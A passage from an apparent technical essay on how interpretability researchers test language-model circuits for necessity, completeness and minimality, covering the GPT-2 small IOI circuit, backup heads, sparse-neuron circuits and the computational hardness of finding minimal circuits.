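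Mueller writes that simple knockouts would find Suzy's rock but miss Billy's. That depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If Billy can still throw, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's rock, so the knockout misses hers too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching held the other heads at their normal outputs.

One view is that a component with a ready backup is not a cause of the behaviour, because the behaviour would have occurred without it. This follows David Hume's definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have existed. The view also matches what a knockout measures, and it is useful in practice because it correctly implies that deleting the three name movers will not stop GPT-2 small from preferring the right name.

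The other position is that the component is a cause because it produced the behaviour in the actual run. As Mueller explains, the philosopher David Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. If it were required, Suzy's rock would not be a cause of the bottle breaking, although it was the only rock that hit the bottle. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about language models, asking whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after a knockout. They suggest using theories of actual causality, which deal with what caused a particular event.

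The second position is better for explaining the intact model. The name movers' attention and their direct effect on the logits in the normal run are the same whether or not other heads could replace them. But this position implies that a component can cause a behavior without being necessary for it. A careful writer would say that the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, and that other heads can replace nearly all of their contribution when all three are knocked out.

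Mueller still recommends counterfactual experiments, since researchers can change any part of a network and observe the result. Mueller advises removing components in groups as well as singly, and activating components that are normally inactive. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case experiments that miss redundant components would miss them systematically. Mueller makes this point in reply to the possible objection that there are too many groups to test and that missing a few redundant components is acceptable.

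### Knocking out the whole circuit

Shi and colleagues tested joint necessity on the same six circuits they had tested for sufficiency. In their stricter test, they checked whether the model without the circuit retains any information about the task. If it retains none, its score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on that prompt.

The test measures dependence with a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships, and repeatedly shuffles the scores to see what values chance would produce. A circuit passes if the test does not reject independence. Among the discovered circuits, only the induction circuit passes, with a p-value of 0.669. The p-values are 0.01 for the IOI and docstring circuits, and lower for greater-than. Both hard-coded circuits pass.

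The independence test doesn't measure whether the model fails at the task without the circuit. If the model without the circuit scored 3 on every prompt, its score would be independent of the full model's, yet it could still do the task. If it failed on every prompt, but by a little less on prompts where the full model scored high, it would not pass the independence test even though the circuit was jointly necessary. As with the equivalence test, a circuit may also pass because there is too little data, and the induction circuit's data came from only 40 text sequences.

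The second test, which Shi and colleagues call partial necessity, measures damage. It compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size, using the same 90% threshold as the sufficiency test, but a pass now means doing more damage when knocked out. The researchers drew the random circuits from two sources:

| Source of random circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
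| The circuit's complement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The whole model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first row shows that each circuit's edges matter more than the edges outside it. The comparison in the second row is harder to pass, because a random circuit drawn from the whole model can include some of the candidate circuit's edges. Passing either comparison supports the claim that removing the circuit does more damage than removing most random circuits of its size, but not the claim that the behaviour fails without it.

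Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits until they included the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the whole model with swapped inputs did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with swapped inputs, because it can reflect quirks of the test data.

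The result is less strange than it sounds, because replacing every activation with its value on a swapped prompt just produces the model's normal output for that prompt. If the swapped prompt is an IOI sentence with three unrelated names, that output should favour neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference would be close to 0. Knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, which could push the difference below 0.

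The test also defines damage as the squared distance from the full model's score. If the full model scores 3.5, a score of 0 counts as damage of 12.25 and a score of −1 counts as 20.25. Removing part of a model can therefore count as more damaging than removing all of it if the partial removal pushes the score below 0. Shi and colleagues do not report whether this happened to the IOI score.

### Necessary for one task or for nearly everything

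A component can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for almost every task, as may be true of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer. To show that a circuit is specific to a task, researchers have to compare how much removing it harms performance on that task with how much removing other tasks' circuits does.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes this comparison for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. It covers five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of that task's prompts. The researchers set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

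To check necessity, they also knocked out random components from outside the circuit, matching the number and types of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

To check specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap. A gap near zero means removing another task's circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as removing the task's own.

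The study used two gradient-based methods for estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP, and two kinds of unit. In the table, "components" are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and "neurons" are individual neurons inside those blocks. Consistency is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
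|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits found by EAP-IG had an average necessity of 0.56, so removing them was far more damaging than removing random components. But their specificity gap was less than one percentage point, which means that removing the circuits for other tasks did nearly the same damage. A researcher who tested each circuit only on its own task would have had good evidence of necessity but would not have seen this.

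The main reason is that the circuits for different tasks overlap. On average, the EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

Excluding the shared components did not leave task-specific circuits either. For most tasks, knocking out the components that belonged to one circuit but not another damaged other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where knocking out the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

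Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The circuits were also not always necessary, since knocking out the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged.

Component circuits still had low specificity under mean ablation, with gaps of only 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP, so zero ablation does not explain the result. Accuracy also cannot fall below zero. If two circuits each contain enough essential MLP blocks to ruin the model, knocking out either one will give the same score, even if one circuit also contains parts specific to the task. The findings apply less directly to the 2022 IOI circuit, which consists only of attention heads, because most of the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B came from MLP blocks.

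## Testing whether anything is missing

A circuit can match the model's score and still lack parts that would matter if another part failed. In the lamp example, {A, B1} lacks B2. The 2022 completeness test checks for such gaps.

### The 2022 procedure

1. Choose a set K of components from the circuit C.
2. Knock out K together with everything outside the circuit, and average the scores. This gives F(C \ K).
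3. Knock out K alone, let the rest of the model respond, and average again. This gives F(M \ K).
4. Take the absolute difference, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, which Wang and colleagues call the incompleteness score.
5. Repeat for as many sets K as possible, and report the largest gap along with the set that produced it.

A single subset with a large gap shows that the circuit is incomplete. Small gaps prove completeness only if the researcher tests every subset, which is rarely possible. The 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each needs two scores. At one second per score, the full test would take more than four years. A circuit of 100 edges has about 10³⁰ subsets.

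Wang and colleagues therefore sampled K in three ways, and also included the empty set:

- They drew ten subsets at random, with every subset equally likely.
- They took whole classes of heads, such as all three name movers. A circuit that loses a whole class should do badly, while the model may have substitutes elsewhere.
- They ran a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time and tries to make the gap as large as possible.

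According to the paper's appendix, each round of the greedy search on the full circuit draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds one of them to K. It chooses the head v with the largest value of

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The researchers ran the search ten times. From all the sets it built, including partial ones, they kept the five with the largest incompleteness scores.

The main text describes this search as maximising the incompleteness score, but the printed formula does not include M. It measures only the change in the circuit's score, whether or not the model's score changes by the same amount. In the lamp example, removing either node from the circuit {A, B1} takes the circuit's score from 1 to 0, so the two nodes tie. If the search picks A first, the model also goes dark, so the gap is zero, and it stays zero after B1 is removed. A search that measured the gap itself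 would pick B1 first, because the model stays lit without it.

The formula may be a misprint, or the code may have followed it. Either way, the large gaps the search found are real, because the researchers computed the incompleteness score for each set before keeping it. But if the code followed the formula, a better search might find larger gaps.

### How the IOI circuit did

With random sets and whole classes, every gap was small, and Wang and colleagues write that these results suggested the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. (The circuit also keeps 87% of the model's score when it runs alone, but that is a coincidence.)

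The random sets were a weak test. A subset drawn this way contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and only about 1.4% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer. The four greedy sets that the paper lists have between four and seven heads. Ten random draws had only about a 14% chance of including a set with seven or fewer. Drawing the size of K first, and then its members, would have covered small sets much better.

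The class test was not fully independent either. The researchers had added the backup name movers to the circuit after discovering them by knocking out the name movers, so using the name movers as K partly repeats an experiment they used to build the circuit.

The paper also gives no threshold for a "small" gap. In its table of minimality results, the circuit scores 2.11 without the three name movers, while a 5% drop would leave the model at about 3.4, a gap of about 1.3. However, the table may come from a separate run, because it lists the whole circuit's score as 2.62 rather than 3.10.

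For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit that they call naive. It has the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads, plus two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, but no backup or negative name movers.

| | Naive circuit | Full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 13 | 26 |
| Gap with nothing removed (faithfulness) | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Random sets | Model scores much higher than circuit | Small gaps |
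| Whole classes | Model scores much higher than circuit | Small gaps |
| Greedy search | Large gaps | Similarly large gaps |

The naive circuit is more faithful than the full one, but it matched the model less well under random and class-based removal. When the name movers are removed, for example, the model still has its backups, while the naive circuit has no other heads dedicated to copying the name. Under greedy search, though, the naive circuit did no worse than the full one. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore improved its match to the model under some removals but did not make it complete.

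In these tests, the circuit stays close to the model when it loses random subsets or whole classes, but not when it loses certain mixed sets, so the results do not support calling it complete.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) applies the test to a circuit for off-by-one addition, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt that 3 + 3 should give 7. For most sets K, the circuit's score differed slightly from the model's, and in the same direction. The paper calls the circuit "partially complete", which is fair because a consistent difference suggests that something outside the circuit contributes a little.

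### What a failure tells an investigator

A large gap means that something outside the circuit affects the score once K is gone. On balance, the missing parts help with the task if the model scores higher than the circuit and hinder it if the model scores lower.

The gap does not identify the missing parts, because C \ K lacks the same parts of M \ K for every K. These are the 118 heads outside the circuit and the circuit's own heads at token positions it leaves out. Some of these matter when K is removed, but any of them could be responsible for the gap, or many could each contribute a little.

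Wang and colleagues note that the greedy sets usually mix heads from several classes and are hard to interpret. All four listed sets contain at least one induction head and one previous-token head, so the model may have another way to signal that a name is repeated. But the search as printed tends to pick heads that matter a lot to the circuit, which could produce the same pattern.

To find the missing part, an investigator can keep K knocked out and also knock out the components outside K, one at a time. In the lamp, once B1 is off, turning off B2 puts out the light, while turning off D has no effect. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in much the same way.

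Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method. The investigator supplies a set S of known components, and the method scores every other component u by

(size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S in place)

Effect size here means how far knocking out u shifts the model's predictions. If S is {B1}, B2 scores 1 because its effect grows from 0 to 1. A scores 0 because it matters equally in both conditions, and D scores 0 because it matters in neither. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers test components only one at a time in the intact model.

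On GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when S was replaced by other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The comparison with intact-model methods favours this one, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups by their effect after the same knockout.

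Adding the method's selected heads to an IOI circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half the gap. In eight other models, adding the selected heads worked better than adding the same number of random heads.

Another approach is to remove the whole circuit and search the rest of the model for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this search found no replacement with meaningful faithfulness in any of four models. It cautions that a backup might appear only with a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges. The search would also miss any backup that depends on part of the removed circuit. With {A, B1} removed, B2 cannot light the lamp alone, so the search finds nothing even though B2 is the part missing from the circuit.

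### Components the test never removes

Both scores in the completeness test depend on which components the researchers treat as removable. In the IOI study, every MLP layer kept running in both the circuit and the model, so an MLP layer that does something essential would create no gap between the two scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the MLP layers separately. Knocking out the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the other 11 has little effect, but knocking out all 11 does about as much damage as knocking out the first alone. Testing the later layers only one at a time would have made them look unimportant.

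The completeness test could therefore show, at best, that no attention head is missing from a circuit that can use every MLP layer. If the MLP layers were candidates too, the 26 heads alone would almost certainly fail the test with K empty, because the model cannot do the task without MLP layers. The researchers would have to decide which MLP layers belong in the circuit, and K could then include those layers.

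The prompts limit the result in the same way, since a component that matters only on other prompts creates no gap on the ones tested. Gao and Gao treat this as a second sense of completeness, and ask whether the heads they named perform their function on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

### What different researchers call completeness

Many papers report "completeness" without running the 2022 test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) check whether their circuits miss any of the model's behaviour by scoring the model with the circuit removed. Chen and colleagues likewise measure how much removing the circuit changes the output. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) divide the probability of the expected next word after removal by its probability in the intact model.

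Researchers who study attribution graphs, which trace influences within a model on a single prompt, use "completeness" differently. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the share of influence that comes from identified sources rather than unexplained error.

| Source | What they measure | Ideal value | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) for many sets K | 0 for every K | Completeness, for the sets tried |
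| Marks and colleagues | (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) | 0 | Joint necessity |
| Chen and colleagues | Difference between the outputs of M \ C and M | As large as possible | Joint necessity |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Probability of the expected word without the circuit, divided by its probability in the full model | 0 | Joint necessity on one prompt |
| *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* | Share of influence that does not come from error nodes | 1 | How much of the computation the graph accounts for |

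Even when the experiment is the same, completeness scales can run in opposite directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues, in an appendix headed "Circuit Completeness (Necessity)", treat 1 as the ideal, while Korznikov and colleagues treat 0 as the ideal. A reader therefore needs to check the formula to tell whether a completeness of 0.9 is good.

If removing the circuit leaves much of the behaviour intact, and removing every candidate does not, the circuit is incomplete. But any circuit that contains a bottleneck will pass the removal test, even if other parts are missing.

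Marks and colleagues' results illustrate the bottleneck problem. They used circuits of sparse autoencoder features to study how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Removing only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, so those few nodes would score close to the ideal 0. Yet a circuit of 86 nodes for one type of sentence kept only 21% of the performance when run alone.

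Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for copying words are another example. Those found with common words lacked some useful edges that were found only with rare words. Yet removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six, so all 75 are essentially perfect by this measure.

### Two ratios on sixteen prompts

Korznikov and colleagues report both sufficiency and joint necessity for each of their circuits, which makes the difference easy to see. Their Sparse Transformer is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active for any token. This encourages each neuron to specialise, so circuits can be small and readable.

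Their main example is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" at a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to the circuit through a search that keeps several candidate circuits at once. They then calculated two ratios, using zero ablation:

share kept = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

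share left = P(eat) without the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit would keep 1 and leave 0. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 0.96 and leaves 0.20, so removing it cuts the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons leaves 0.998. The researchers then repeated the search on 15 more prompts, with up to 50 neurons for each. The table shows six of the 16 results.

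| Expected word | Smallest circuit that keeps at least 0.95 | Share left after removing that circuit | Smallest circuit whose removal leaves at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 neurons | 0.198 | 11 neurons |
| table | 19 neurons | 0.008 | 4 neurons |
| cry | 15 neurons | 0.009 | 3 neurons |
| read | 10 neurons | 0.596 | None within 50 |
| mirror | 3 neurons | 0.905 | None within 50 |
| paper | None within 50 | – | 18 neurons |

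Three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but when they are removed, "mirror" keeps 90% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that redundant pathways support the same word. The three-neuron circuit is sufficient but incomplete, and in this case the removal test reveals the incompleteness.

"Cry" shows the opposite pattern. Removing three neurons cuts the prediction's probability by at least four-fifths, but reproducing the prediction requires 15 neurons. Someone who looked only at the share of probability left after removal could call the three-neuron circuit nearly complete, although it lacks neurons needed to make the prediction.

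Most of the circuits do well on both ratios. Fifteen of the 16 prompts have a circuit that keeps at least 0.95, with a median size of 12 neurons. Fourteen have a circuit whose removal leaves at most 0.2. These results support claims about sufficiency and joint necessity on individual prompts. The study did not remove matching parts from both the circuit and the model, so it did not test completeness in the 2022 sense.

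### Error nodes in attribution graphs

To build an attribution graph, researchers usually train a second network to approximate parts of the model, such as its MLP layers, with features that are easier to interpret. They then trace how strongly the prompt's tokens and the active features influence one another and the final logits. The approximation is never perfect, so the graph also has error nodes, which represent what the features failed to reproduce.

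Two scores summarise how much of the graph these errors account for. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens or features rather than errors, averaged across nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone.

Suppose an output depends on a chain of two features, and at each of the three steps 80% of the input comes from the previous link and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because every node gets 80% of its input from an identified source. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because only about half of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

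The amount left to the error nodes can be considerable. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several feature networks of this kind on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best method left 27% of the variation in the MLP layers' outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the standard method. It also scored higher on completeness and replacement, and they describe the resulting circuits as "more complete".

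Here, "more complete" means that less of the influence comes from errors. Calculating the score doesn't involve knocking anything out. A backup that is inactive on the prompt has no influence and can't lower the score, so even a perfect score would not rule out missing backups. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* calls both scores sufficiency metrics, which is closer to what they measure, but neither tests sufficiency directly because that would require running the identified features alone.

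### Three objections to the 2022 criterion

Niels and Iván object that the completeness criterion includes faithfulness as a special case, so an unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete and the second test adds nothing.

One possible fix is to compare only how far the two scores fall when K is removed. Niels and Iván note that this would count some clearly incomplete circuits as complete. In their version of the lamp, where A does half the task, removing A lowers the score of the circuit {A} from 0.5 to 0 and the model's from 1 to 0.5. Both fall by 0.5, so {A} passes even though it lacks everything needed for the other half of the task. A better option is to keep the original criterion and report the gap for the empty set separately. For the IOI circuit, that gap is 0.46, so faithfulness alone does not explain a gap of 3.09.

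Their second objection is that the test only removes parts of the circuit and never adds any, although the purpose of a completeness test would seem to be finding out what to add. This is only partly right. Adding everything outside the circuit to C \ K gives M \ K, so the test does add parts, but all at once. It can detect that something is missing but can't show what to add; finding that out requires a method such as conditional co-ablation.

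Adding heads only when they make the circuit more faithful would not work either. The IOI circuit includes 13 heads that the naive circuit lacks, and they made it less faithful, so a researcher who followed that rule could have rejected the backup heads.

Niels and Iván also point out that a circuit can fail because it includes only one of two parts that cancel each other out. Removing that part makes the circuit pass, but adding the other part would fix it too, so the label "incomplete" is less misleading than it seems.

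The third objection is that the formula for completeness requires more than the verbal definition does. Wang and colleagues define a complete circuit as one that contains "all the nodes used to perform the task". A backup head that does nothing until another head fails is not used in the normal run, yet a circuit must include it to satisfy the formula.

Whether backups belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit is for, so no experiment can settle it. Predicting what will happen when parts of the model are deleted requires the backups, but explaining the intact model may not. A researcher with the second aim could change the test by holding the heads outside the circuit at their normal outputs while removing K. Backups could not then respond to the removal, so a circuit would no longer fail for omitting them. The result would support a narrower claim, that the circuit includes the heads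 that matter while everything outside it behaves normally.

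## Testing whether any part is superfluous

"Minimal" can mean that every part of a circuit matters in some context (node-wise minimality), that no proper subset of the circuit is sufficient (subset-minimality), or that no sufficient circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts (the smallest circuit).

A subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest sufficient circuit. Suppose the lamp in the earlier example also has a switch E that lights it on its own, so that the output is (A AND (B1 OR B2)) OR E. {A, B1} is still subset-minimal, since neither A nor B1 can light the lamp alone. But {E} is also sufficient, and it has only one node.

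The claims also differ in how hard they are to support and to refute.

| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Node-wise minimality | For each component v, one set K after whose removal v changes the score | A component that changes nothing, whatever K is |
| Subset-minimality | Every proper subset of the circuit fails | One proper subset that is sufficient |
| Smallest circuit | Every smaller circuit in the model fails | One smaller sufficient circuit |

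Node-wise minimality needs only one well-chosen experiment per component. The other two claims are easy to refute and, in general, very expensive to establish.

### The 2022 test on the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested node-wise minimality for each of the 26 heads in their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit:

1. Pick a head v and a set K of other heads in the circuit.
2. Run the circuit without K to get F(C \ K).
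3. Run it without K and without v to get F(C \ (K ∪ {v})).
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, which is the minimality score.
5. If the score is small, try another K.

For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class. The table shows five of the 26 results. Head 7.3 is head 3 in layer 7. The percentages are shares of the full model's score, 3.56.

| Head v | Class | K | F(C \ K) | F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) | Minimality score |
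|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 (37%) |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 (5%) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 (26%) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 (6%) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All 12 other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 (1%) |

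The duplicate-token head gives the clearest result. After the other two heads in its class have been removed, removing it lowers the circuit's remaining score by more than two-thirds.

Removing head 10.7 raises the circuit's score above the full model's. The head still passes because the test uses the absolute difference in score. That is reasonable for a test of relevance, since a head that works against the right answer does affect the behaviour. But passing doesn't show that the circuit needs the head to do the task. Head 9.6 is a regular name mover, yet removing it after the other two also makes the circuit do slightly better.

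To test the backups, Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, then six backups one at a time, recording the change at each step. The score fell from 2.11 to 0.81. For the last two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, they used a different K that also included the negative heads. Removing all 13 heads, half of the circuit, gave a score of 0.41. Restoring either 9.0 or 11.9 raised it to 0.45.

That is the weakest result in the table, and Wang and colleagues count it as nontrivial because it is at least 1% of the original logit difference. They give no reason for choosing 1%. Each head has 2²⁵ possible sets K, about 33 million. Choosing a favourable one is legitimate, because the claim is only that some K exists, but a low threshold is easy to pass with so many to choose from. The researchers also didn't add any of the 118 heads outside the circuit and run the same test, so a reader can't tell whether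 an irrelevant head would also have reached 1%.

Even if the 1% effect is real, it is very weak evidence about what head 9.0 does in normal operation. A logit difference of 0.45 corresponds to odds of about 1.57 to 1 in favour of the right name, and 0.41 to about 1.51 to 1, so the head slightly improves a circuit that can barely do the task. In the intact model, the odds are about 35 to 1 and the name movers are active, so the head might have a larger, smaller or different effect there.

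To learn about normal operation, a researcher has to remove the head while everything else is in place. The published table gives this result directly for only one head, 9.9, whose removal lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.26. When a class has two heads, K is a single head, so a reader can work out four more results. Removing previous-token head 4.11 alone lowers the score to 1.75, and removing only its partner, 2.2, lowers it to 2.28. Removing either negative head alone raises the score above 3.1. For the other 21 heads, the table has no such figure and supports only the claim that each one changes the score in at least one context.

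### Parts that cancel each other out

A circuit can pass the node-wise test even though most of its parts contribute nothing to the task. Niels and Iván describe a model whose output is the sum of three nodes. Node A does the task perfectly. The other two, named −1 and +1, always output those values. They cancel when both are present, but if only one is present, the sum is wrong and the task score is 0.

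| Circuit | F | Sufficient | Complete | Node-wise minimal | Subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| {A} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {A, −1} | 0 | No | No | Yes | No |

The full model in the top row meets all the 2022 criteria, although A alone does just as well. Removing either constant unbalances the sum and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each constant looks essential. Only removing both shows that neither was needed. Niels and Iván take this as a strong reason to calculate minimality for every subset of nodes rather than for each node alone.

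Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how the researcher divides the computation into nodes. Suppose we merge the two constants into one node, O, which always outputs 0. Removing O never changes the score, so {A, O} is not minimal. The computation is the same as before, but the circuit now has a superfluous part, which it didn't have when the constants were separate nodes. Moving to a finer division, from whole layers to heads or from heads to edges, could likewise turn a circuit with a superfluous part into one without any.

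Niels and Iván also try a finer division with an extra node, Σ, which adds the two constants before passing the result on. They argue that Σ has a low minimality score because removing it removes only the cancelling pair. That is true while both constants are present, but once −1 is gone, Σ passes on the uncancelled +1, and removing Σ repairs the output. The 2022 definition requires only one suitable K, so Σ meets it too.

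The bottom row of the table is also odd. {A, −1} counts as node-wise minimal, although removing −1 raises its score from 0 to 1 and makes the circuit complete.

Trained models won't contain constants this tidy, but partial cancellation is common, as Patrawala and colleagues found for neighbouring layers. A researcher who removes components only one at a time could therefore keep a pair that the task doesn't need.

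### Comparing each edge with random ones

How large does an effect have to be before it counts? Shi and colleagues answer this with a comparison group, which the 2022 test lacks. They test edges, on the same six circuits that they tested for sufficiency and necessity. The effect of an edge e is

δ(e, C) = average over prompts of |s(C(x)) − s(C₋ₑ(x))|

where s is the task score and C₋ₑ is the circuit without e. The test then works as follows:

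1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure δ.
2. Pad the original circuit with a random path from the model's input to its output that adds at least one new edge.
3. Remove one of the new edges at random and measure δ again.
4. Repeat the padding many times. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 for each of the others.
5. Call the original edge unnecessary if the data rule out that it has a larger effect than 90% of the random edges.

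A circuit fails the test if even one edge is found to be unnecessary. The test still favours the circuit, because each edge counts as necessary until there is evidence that it isn't, and correcting for testing many edges makes it harder to conclude that any one edge is unnecessary.

The two hard-coded circuits and the induction circuit pass, while the IOI and greater-than circuits fail. Shi and colleagues write in the main text that the docstring circuit passes, but in the appendix they write that it fails and that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones. They also note that the random edges in this model all have effects close to zero. An edge can therefore have a larger effect than most of them and still contribute almost nothing.

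Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the failing circuits in order of effect, smallest first. The greater-than circuit lost about 50% of its edges and stayed as faithful as before. The IOI circuit could lose about 20% with little change, though its faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which they link to the negative heads. Since a smaller part of each circuit does about as well as the whole, neither circuit is subset-minimal at the level of edges, at least by this measure of faithfulness.

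This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a head can matter even if some of its edges don't. Shi and colleagues test each edge with the rest of the circuit in place, but an edge into a backup head may have no effect until the name movers fail. Some of the removable 20% could therefore be edges that a complete circuit needs.

The comparison also relies on the random paths being useless. If the circuit is missing something important, a random path may include it and make the circuit's own edges look weak by comparison.

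### What it costs to find a minimal circuit

Testing every possible circuit is infeasible. *K-MSHC* (2025), which searches for small sets of attention heads that are sufficient for a task, estimates that finding the smallest set takes about 2ⁿ trials for a model with n heads. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, that is about 10⁴³ trials. The method therefore looks for an approximate answer. It knocks out windows of neighbouring layers to see which layers matter, then narrows down the heads in those layers with a binary search and random pruning.

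A clever algorithm might avoid most of those trials. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether one could exist for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain neurons without attention, and treats every neuron as a separate component. Several of the problems it studies are NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

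| Problem, for a single input | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Fast |
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open |
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit | Hard even to approximate |

The size-limited search in the second row becomes even harder if the circuit has to match the model on every possible input. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help in general, and neither does approximation. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, as well as several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally.

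These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network (assuming the usual conjectures), but a particular trained network may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. Their results apply more directly to searches for individual neurons in a language model's MLP layers than to searches among 144 heads. The single-input problems are NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

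The fast problem in the top row is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Removing at least one of its parts breaks the behaviour, but any number of its other parts may be superfluous. A binary search finds such a circuit by listing the components in some order and looking for a point where removing everything before it leaves the behaviour intact, but removing one more component breaks it. For a thousand components, this takes about ten trials.

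Suppose the nodes of the original four-node lamp are listed in the order A, B1, B2, D. Removing A and B1 puts the lamp out, so the search tries removing only A, which also puts it out. The search then stops and returns the whole lamp, including the useless D, with A as the breaking point. If the order is D, B1, A, B2, the same search returns {A, B2}, which happens to be as small as possible.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of ACDC, which goes through components one at a time and removes each one if the damage is small. ACDC runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these can contain many superfluous parts.

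### When removing one part at a time is enough

Hadad and colleagues prove that a simple search returns a subset-minimal circuit if monotonicity holds, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. The search starts with the whole model and goes through the components once, in a fixed order. It removes each component if what remains is still sufficient, and otherwise keeps it.

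The proof is short:

1. The final circuit, C, is sufficient, because the search accepted only removals that preserved sufficiency.
2. Suppose that C were not subset-minimal. Then some proper subset, C′, would also be sufficient. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′.
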